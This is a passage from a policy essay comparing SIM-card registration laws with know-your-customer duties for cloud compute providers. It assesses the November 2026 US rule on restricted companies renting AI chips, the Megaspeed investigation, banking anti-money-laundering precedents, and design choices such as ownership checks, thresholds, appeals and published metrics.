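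A long relationship gives the provider more chances to notice something odd, but the provider may still not see clearly what the customer is doing. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim point out that privacy and confidentiality terms prevent cloud providers from seeing customers' precise activities. A provider knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but may not know which model is running on them.

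This affects some parts of the November rule more than others. A data center can easily see that a customer has 1,000 chips, but it has much more trouble telling whether a French customer is training a model for a client in Shanghai, or whether a Chinese customer uses its chips only to recommend videos. For those questions, it depends largely on what the customer says.

The scheme that Egan and Heim proposed counts how much computing a customer does over time, so a provider may not know at the start which customers will pass the limit. Egan and Heim therefore suggest warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the limit. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and a customer runs 20,000 H100s at 40 percent of their maximum speed. The customer would reach the limit after 146 days, with warnings on about day 73 and day 117. The provider would have months to ask questions, whereas an agent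 who sells a SIM has a few minutes. But if the customer divides the work equally between two providers that do not share information, each sees only half of it, and the customer does not trigger the 80 percent warning at either.

### Stolen cards, straw companies and split orders

Small cloud accounts resemble SIM cards most closely. A hacker who opens one with a stolen payment card and a photograph of someone else's passport is doing much the same thing as a dealer who registers SIMs with stolen documents.

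Cardholders will often notice and dispute a hacker's charges on a stolen card, whereas somebody whose name is on a false SIM registration may never find out. The compute provider may have to refund the disputed charges, so it has its own reason to look for stolen cards. But a hacker might finish an attack before the cardholder sees a bill, and could pay in cryptocurrency instead.

Above the threshold, the equivalent of a straw registrant is a straw company that rents the chips under its own name and lets somebody else use them. Its papers are genuine, so a check against the company register would find nothing wrong. The data center operator would have to look for other signs, such as a firm with four employees and no product signing an $18 million contract.

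Resellers make those signs less useful because they rent capacity for other people. If a small firm says it is reselling 5,000 chips to dozens of customers, the size of the order no longer looks strange. National Law Review describes the due diligence in the November rule as "two layers deep," since the chip supplier must know about the data center's customers. A reseller adds another layer, so the supplier depends on what the reseller learned from its customer and passed on to the data center. The SIM trade had similar problems with its chains of distributors and agents.

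Splitting an order across several names is easy with SIMs because each card works separately. A scammer can use 400 cards in 80 names about as well as 400 in one name. Splitting works less well for chips used to train a large model, because they have to exchange results constantly. A company that rented 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centers would have 7,000 chips but would struggle to use them as one machine. In its estimates, ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for training the most advanced models.

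Splitting works much better once the model is trained, because separate data centers can serve different users with little need to communicate. ChinaTalk argues that the threshold is low enough to catch large deployments of this kind, but a company willing to manage many small sites could stay below it.

How a rule counts capacity determines which ways of splitting purchases can get around it. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule let each recipient receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, in any number of shipments, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A company would have gained nothing by splitting its purchases into small orders. But ten straw companies could together have received 269 million TPP, or about 17,000 H100s, if nobody noticed they were connected.

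The November rule instead adds up restricted companies' capacity across linked data centers, including sites linked only by software. But a customer might link two sites with its own software without telling either operator, and neither operator would then have a reason to add the other's chips to its total.

### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed, based in Singapore, is under criminal investigation in the United States over the suspected diversion of advanced Nvidia chips to China. It also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Shipping restricted chips to China without a license was clearly illegal. Renting to Chinese customers seemed legal at the time, although BIS now says some of it was not.

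The allegations come mainly from the New York Times. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, the newspaper reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or sent them to China. The company emerged in 2023 when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, set up an offshore unit in Singapore. ChinaTalk puts Megaspeed's reported purchases at $7.5 billion or more.

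The US government has confirmed less than this. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarizes a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments published on November 17, 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed's premises with the Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The statement announces no charges against the company or its former chief executive, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

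Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, and Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed has ties to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, the New York Times also reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sell listing. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed.

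If the report about 7Road is correct, a check on Megaspeed's owners when it first ordered chips could have revealed the Chinese connection. The sums involved would have justified an expensive check. This is the best reason to think identifying large compute customers could work better than registering SIMs.

But the case also gives critics some support. If the subsidiary kept receiving chips without permission, refusing one company did not stop a related company from buying, much as someone who loses a SIM can get another in a relative's name. If Nvidia had permission, the government knew about the customer and let the sales continue. Senator Maria Cantwell accuses Commerce of this second kind of failure in a letter quoted by MeriTalk, saying the department delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. Nigeria's former minister made a similar complaint about SIM registration,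 that the authorities did not use the information they had.

### Tracing an offender or refusing a customer

SIM registration and the 2024 proposal mainly help to trace offenders after an offence. The November rule is meant to keep a class of companies from getting large amounts of computing power without BIS approval. BIS does not need to wait for a Chinese company to do something harmful with the chips.

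Evasion can do less harm when the aim is to refuse customers than when it is to trace offenders. Suppose 99 percent of phone users register honestly but every kidnapper uses a stranger's SIM. The register is 99 percent accurate but leads police to none of the kidnappers. Now suppose a restricted company wants 100,000 chips and can secretly rent only 30,000 through straw companies. The rule has still kept 70,000 chips from it. Refusal can partly succeed because a developer of large AI models needs so many chips.

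Identifying an offender can be useful long after the offense, since police who find the right name a year later can still arrest the person. However, a data center that discovers after a year that its customer was working for a company in Beijing can only cut off access to its chips, and by then the company may have trained its model and kept a copy.

The SIM evidence on attribution mostly applies to the 2024 proposal. The false names that hampered South African and German investigators would probably be common in cloud providers' customer records too, although payment details and IP addresses might help identify some of the customers who gave them.

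Evidence about straw registrants and SIM sellers is more useful for assessing the November rule than evidence about crime. When Kenyan relatives lent their names and Tanzanian agents made extra registrations, the paperwork looked complete, but the wrong person got the service. The crime figures from Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines are almost irrelevant, because the rule can succeed without a fall in crime.

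The rule is also not a ban. BIS will decide applications case by case, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to issuing licenses. BIS has not said which factors it will consider. If it approves most applications, the main effect will be that the government knows who rents the chips, which would make the rule more like a register.

### What would a refused company use instead?

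A scammer who cannot get a local SIM can often switch to an internet account the same day. A cluster of several thousand advanced chips is harder to replace, but Chinese companies have other sources. ChinaTalk estimates that overseas rentals provide about a fifth of China's computing power, and about a third of what the country can use to train the most advanced models, with that third equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. These shares are very uncertain, since in April, before revising its model, ChinaTalk estimated that rentals were more than a third of all Chinese compute.

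Even a perfectly enforced rule would therefore leave most of China's compute in place. Companies could also use more chips made in China, buy smuggled chips, or apply to buy some American chips legally under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). They might be able to rent from American data centers too, although ChinaTalk expects the bureau to clarify whether the rule covers those. ChinaTalk also says Chinese developers might try harder to steal American models, which would save them the cost of training.

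A ChinaTalk article estimates how long the rule would delay China in reaching a given amount of computing power, counting only large clusters. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, the six-month delay in the article's headline would require stopping roughly half of the rented compute.

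The largest unknown in the model is how much the rule will stop. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it fully and worries that companies will abuse the exception for recommender systems. It also expects the gap in AI capabilities to be smaller than the gap in compute, partly because Chinese developers can learn from American models. The estimate comes from supporters of the rule, but they at least state what it depends on.

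The United States also has more influence over foreign suppliers than most countries have over foreign SIM issuers. An Austrian regulator cannot make a phone company on another continent check its customers. The Commerce Department can threaten to withhold chips from a data center in Malaysia, and has said it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). This influence depends on data centers wanting American chips, and an operator that serves mainly Chinese customers could do without them if Chinese chips become good enough.

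### Banks as a rival precedent

Supporters of compute KYC usually compare it to banking, as Egan and Heim did in 2023. Banks have to establish who owns a company before they open its account, watch for unusual transactions, and report suspicions to the authorities. They can also refuse or close an account. This relationship is more like a long contract with a data center than the sale of a SIM.

Banking's anti-money-laundering rules are not an obvious success, though. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), estimated that the rules reduce criminals' finances by less than 0.1 percent and that complying with them costs over a hundred times as much as the authorities recover. These figures rest on rough estimates of criminals' income and leave out deterrence. If a trafficker gives up because no bank will take his money, the authorities have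 nothing to recover, but the rules have worked. Deterrence is as hard to measure here as the effect of Mexico's first register on extortion.

There is better evidence on how easily someone can hide behind a company. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Under international standards, such firms should identify their clients. Almost half of the replies included no request for proper identification, and 22 percent included no request for any identity documents.

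The experiment tested company-formation firms but not banks, and a data center might check a customer worth $18 million more carefully. But a data center that asks who owns its customer will often depend on records these firms created. The study therefore suggests that straw companies could be as serious a problem for compute as straw registrants were for SIMs.

Banks' checks on customers have also harmed some legitimate ones. When a customer seems risky and brings in little profit, a bank may find it cheaper to close the account than to investigate. Charities and money-transfer businesses have lost accounts this way. A data center could similarly turn away every startup with a Chinese investor, even though the November rule would allow it to serve many of these startups. They would be easier to compensate or exempt than millions of phone users without identity cards, but they might not learn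 why they were refused.

Banking is still the better guide to the November rule, while SIM registration is the better guide to a rule for every small account. Supporters can cite banks as an example of companies that check ownership and monitor customers for years, which few phone companies have tried to do. But the evidence on results is about as incomplete for banks as it is for SIMs, so it doesn't prove that KYC works.

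### Can the authorities act in time?

A critic can accept that large compute contracts differ from SIM sales and still expect the rule to work poorly. Identity checks mostly catch people who are careless or poor, and a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips need not be either. It can hire good lawyers, set up respectable intermediaries in several countries, and use data centers that need the business. On this view, having fewer customers to check helps less than it seems to, because the ones who matter will not be listed under their own names.

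Supporters can reply that a large customer has to stay hidden for much longer than a scammer does. A scam call may last ten minutes, but a training run on thousands of chips can last months, during which the customer must pay its bills and keep its intermediaries quiet. A former employee or an unusual payment could expose the customer. BIS can also act without a conviction by telling suppliers that they need a license to ship chips to a suspicious data center, which can stop new deliveries while the investigation continues.

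This reply depends on how fast the authorities move. Nvidia stopped listing Megaspeed as an acceptable buyer about a month after Commerce asked for its records, but Commerce had opened its investigation the year before. If the reports about the Malaysian subsidiary are right, chips then kept arriving for another eight months. In that time, a customer with 20,000 H100s could have completed the 146-day training run in the earlier example with more than three months to spare.

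## What would a compute rule have to do to avoid the failures seen with SIM cards?

SIM registration laws failed in five ways. The person in the register was often not the user, everyone had to register regardless of risk, officials and thieves could misuse the records, honest people lost service, and governments did not measure the results properly. A compute rule could address each failure with a design choice, though each choice has a drawback. Neither the 2024 American proposal nor the November 2026 rule makes all five choices.

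### Check who uses the chips, and check again

A SIM seller checks the buyer once, and the buyer can then give the SIM to anyone. A compute provider would have to find out who owns and controls its customer and, if the customer is a reseller, who the reseller's customers are. It would also have to repeat the check, because a company can change its owners or clients mid-contract. Good times to repeat it are at contract renewal, when the company changes hands, and when it starts using many more chips. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests asking who signs the contract, who ultimately benefits from the computing, and whether the use has changed since installation.

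Tracing a company's owners takes much more time and money than checking its name against a list. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they own at least half the shares. These stakes are added together, so the restrictions would cover a firm if one blacklisted company owned 30 percent of it and another owned 25 percent. The government's screening list does not include these firms. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025) warns that finding them takes extra time and money, especially when ownership is opaque.

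A data center may also have no right to the information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that existing contracts may not let operators see their customers' customers. New contracts could require customers to report changes, but operators would have to renegotiate the old ones.

Both American designs cover ownership and resellers, but they are weaker on repeat checks. The yearly certification in the 2024 proposal covers a provider's program, not each customer. Under the November rule, a data center needs a license if it later takes on a restricted use, but a chip supplier's duty depends on what the supplier knows at the time of sale. If the data center orders no chips for two years, its supplier may have no reason to ask about the data center's customers during that time.

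The draft *SIM Card Registration (Amendment and Consolidation) Regulation 2026* (2026), from Papua New Guinea's telecoms regulator, NICTA, would require operators to verify the owner of every active SIM at least once every 12 months. A compute rule could require the same check for large customers.

### Set a threshold and add up linked accounts

Mexico has had to register more than 100 million lines to find a small number of extortionists. A compute threshold would spare most customers from registration, but it only works if somebody adds up all the compute that each customer controls.

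Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s from one data center and 400 from another, through two subsidiaries. The contracts come to 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP. Neither exceeds 12 million, but they total 14.2 million. Each data center's operator could trace its customer to the parent in Beijing without knowing about the other contract. The November rule does not add the two together unless the data centers are linked.

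To close this gap, a rule would have to count compute by ultimate parent company across all providers. Providers would have to report contracts well below the level that requires a license so that the regulator could add them up. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had a similar arrangement for small orders. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, suppliers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more, and buyers had to tell BIS when they reached their yearly maximum. The drawback is that the government would hold commercial information about many companies that need no license.

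Papua New Guinea's draft would limit each person to six active SIMs across all operators. Operators can count them because each adult has one digital ID. But the limit applies only to individuals, and a company would register just its name, office, registration number and a representative's digital ID. Under the draft, someone who wanted more SIMs could perhaps set up a company. A compute threshold would have the same weakness if it applied to each company separately without tracing who owned it.

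A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as chips improve. According to the National Law Review, 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s exceed 12 million TPP. BIS would need to revisit the threshold regularly to keep the rule aimed at large customers. The 2024 proposal has no threshold for identity checks, so it would repeat this failure of SIM registration.

### Confirm a fact without keeping the document

Papua New Guinea plans to let adults register SIM cards without phone companies storing scans of their passports or other identity documents, so thieves could not steal the scans from those companies. An adult would get a SevisPass, the national digital ID, and keep it in an app. When they registered a SIM, the app would confirm their identity through a government data exchange, and the phone company would receive a token, a code showing that the check succeeded.

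Under the draft, the company would store only the token or digital ID number, the SIM and phone numbers, the SIM's status, and limited technical data. It could not keep raw fingerprints or face scans unless a law explicitly allowed it. The GSMA pointed out in 2016 that operators who can check a national register need to store only the data that confirm the check.

The government has wavered over whether to make SevisPass compulsory. In March 2026, NICTA's *SIM Registration Regulation (Amendment and Consolidation) 2026 Consultation Response to Comments Report* called this "premature" because the digital ID system was still under development. But by October, Macdonald reported, officials were finalizing rules that would give people 12 months to link their SIMs to a SevisPass.

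Tokens would limit the damage from a breach of a phone company's files, but the identity data would still exist in the central system, where a breach could be worse. SC Media's *Papua New Guinea seeks feedback on digital ID overhaul and new laws* (2026) reports that the data-protection law that would require encryption of biometric data was still a bill in August 2026. Tokens also would not stop officials from searching the records too much. The draft requires police to make a written request giving the officer's rank, the legal basis and the purpose, but it does not itself require a court order. A token shows who registered a SIM, so it does not help if that person gives the SIM to a cousin.

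An approved auditor could examine a compute customer's ownership papers and give the data center a signed, dated statement that no restricted company owns or controls the customer. The data center would keep the statement and never see the directors' passports. The auditor would have to keep the papers safely for a fixed period in case investigators needed them. But a careless or corrupt auditor could approve hundreds of straw companies, much as a dishonest SIM agent can register hundreds of cards.

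The 2024 proposal would have providers keep payment details and IP addresses. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* argues that this conflicts with data minimization (collecting only the data a task requires) and may violate the EU's data-protection law. The November rule does not require passports, but it is unclear whether BIS would accept an auditor's statement as proof of a data center's customer checks.

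### Give refused customers a way back

Some people lost their phone service because they were still waiting for an identity card. A start-up that loses access to its chips could lose a half-trained model or have to shut down a product that its customers rely on. It should get notice and a reason, a chance to offer other proof of identity, an appeal to someone other than the provider, and time to move its work.

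Papua New Guinea's draft offers some of this. If a person misses the yearly check, the operator first restricts the SIM, which can still receive calls and messages and reach emergency numbers and the operator's call center. The operator must then give the owner at least 30 days' notice before disconnecting it. Existing rules let a "reputable person," such as a pastor or village magistrate, vouch for people without papers, and NICTA said in March that it would keep flexible options. A compute provider could similarly accept audited accounts or a lawyer's certificate from a company whose country has no public register of owners.

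The draft is weaker on appeals because only phone companies can appeal to the official panel. The government's digital ID policy promises that nobody will lose essential services for lack of a digital ID, but Biometric Update's *Papua New Guinea’s voluntary digital ID is becoming harder to avoid* (2026) asks whether the promise is legally binding and which services count as essential. The draft also set a deadline of June 30, 2026, only four months after the consultation closed. Vodafone had asked for a transition of up to 36 months.

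Notice periods help evaders too. If a customer is 146 days from finishing a training run, 30 days' notice lets it do about a fifth of the remaining work. A provider could instead stop new computing at once and let the customer download its files, but an evader could then take away a partly trained model. Blocking downloads until the appeal ends would prevent that but do more harm to a wrongly accused customer, so it is important to decide appeals quickly.

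The 2024 proposal would let providers verify customers by means other than documents. The November rule gives data centers a 90-day transition and allows 30 days to complete shipments already on their way. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to prepare for possible interruptions to service. Law firms' summaries of the rule mention no way for a customer to appeal if a data center turns it away.

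### Measure the rule and give it an end date

After RENAUT, Mexican senators could not tell from the crime figures they had whether the register had worked. A compute rule should require the government to record conditions before the rule starts and publish the same indicators every year. It should expire unless the government renews it after an independent review. NICTA would have to send the cabinet quarterly reports on how many people have a SevisPass and how many SIMs are linked to one, but those counts would not show whether fraud had fallen.

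A compute regulator could publish three more useful indicators:

- **License applications:** how many it received, approved and refused, how much TPP they covered, and how long the decisions took.
- **Confirmed diversions:** how often inspectors found a restricted company using chips that required a license nobody had obtained, along with the number of inspections and how much TPP was involved.
- **Wrongful refusals:** how many refused customers an independent reviewer later found eligible, as a share of the refusals reviewed.

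Each indicator is easy to misread by itself. A low number of applications could mean that few restricted companies rent chips or that many are hiding. Confirmed diversions will rise with the number of inspections even if evasion stays the same, so some inspections should be random. If inspectors choose 50 data centers at random and find diversion at four, or 8 percent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent. A fall to two cases the next year would therefore be weak evidence that diversion had declined.

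Wrongful refusals are the hardest to count, because many refused customers will go elsewhere. Reviewers could examine a random sample of refusals or send invented customers to providers, as *Global Shell Games* did with company-formation firms. Some invented customers should look legitimate, because otherwise a provider could pass the test by refusing everyone.

BIS could still build part of a baseline. The license applications that existing data centers file during the 90-day transition should show how much capacity they were already renting to restricted companies. According to the National Law Review, the monthly reports on chips sent to American-owned recipients in Malaysia and four other countries will list the companies, their ultimate parents, the number of chips and their TPP. BIS could publish totals without naming anyone.

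Neither American design appears to include an expiry date or a duty to publish results. With an expiry date, a restricted company might wait for the rule to lapse, and investors would not know what to plan for. An expiry date also does not guarantee a serious review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms for one year, until November 9, 2026. The bureau had to decide by then whether to extend the suspension, but a rule would need a separate review clause to make the agency show its evidence.

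### A start-up that rents 200 chips

Suppose a medical imaging start-up in Nairobi rents 200 H100s for a year through a reseller in Amsterdam. The chips are in a Finnish data center run by an American cloud provider. At $2.74 per chip per hour, the bill is about $4.8 million. The chips total 3.2 million TPP, roughly a quarter of the November rule's threshold. Even 200 B300s would total 10.8 million, still below the threshold.

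Under the 2024 proposal, the start-up would have to go through the full identity check because it is foreign. The reseller would do the check, and the American provider would have to make sure the reseller's program was good enough. A report on AI training would be very unlikely, because 200 H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed would need about 40 years to perform 10^26 operations.

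Under the November rule, nobody needs a license because of the start-up. But the chip supplier may ask the data center about its customers, and the data center would then have to ask the reseller. If the start-up secretly belonged to a Chinese company, its 200 chips could matter, because the data center might already be renting 600 to other restricted companies. The rule leaves unclear, among other things, whether BIS would add the 200 and the 600 together.

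| Question | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule | What an evader might falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Reseller collects name, address and contact details | Data center needs the customer's headquarters, through the reseller | Company papers or a stolen identity |
| Who owns it? | Reseller asks about control and stakes of 25 percent or more | Data center looks for restricted owners and its ultimate parent | Shareholders, directors and the source of funds |
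| How does it pay and connect? | Reseller records payment details and IP addresses | No specific list | Payment account and location |
| Who is the work for? | Not a main question, except for large AI training runs | Data center asks whether it serves a restricted company | Client contracts and the purpose of the work |

A Chinese company in the start-up's place would have little reason to lie under the 2024 proposal, since the provider could normally serve it after identifying it. A hacker would have to give a false name and hide the payment trail. Under the November rule, the Chinese company could rent 200 H100s openly if the data center had few other restricted customers, and would need to hide its identity only to rent more. Five start-ups with 200 H100s each would give it 15.8 million TPP, but each would need believable owners, money and products, and none could reveal its connection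 to the others. An annual check on all five would be much harder to pass than a single check at sign-up.

### Do these duties favor large providers?

Small providers can object that ownership checks cost nearly as much for them as for a large competitor. Suppose a compliance team costs $500,000 a year. At $2.74 an hour, a provider that rents out 1,000 H100s all year earns $24 million, so the team costs about 2 percent of the provider's revenue. For a provider with 100,000 chips, the share is 0.02 percent. A small reseller may also have to reveal its customers to the cloud provider that supplies it, which could then offer those customers a better price.

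A threshold partly answers the objection, because a small provider with few restricted customers will not need a license. But it still has to know who its customers are and prove this to its chip supplier. Auditors' statements would reduce that cost if a start-up could be checked once and show every provider the result. They would also let a reseller prove its customers' eligibility without naming them. Regulators could also control the price of checks. Papua New Guinea's draft requires the digital ID authority to publish its fees for identity checks, get NICTA's approval and charge all phone companies on the same terms.

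Shared checks would still leave American-owned recipients in Malaysia with an advantage. The November rule exempts them from needing a license, while a local competitor needs one even if it has no Chinese customers. BIS could offer local companies the same exemption if they passed an independent ownership check and accepted inspections.
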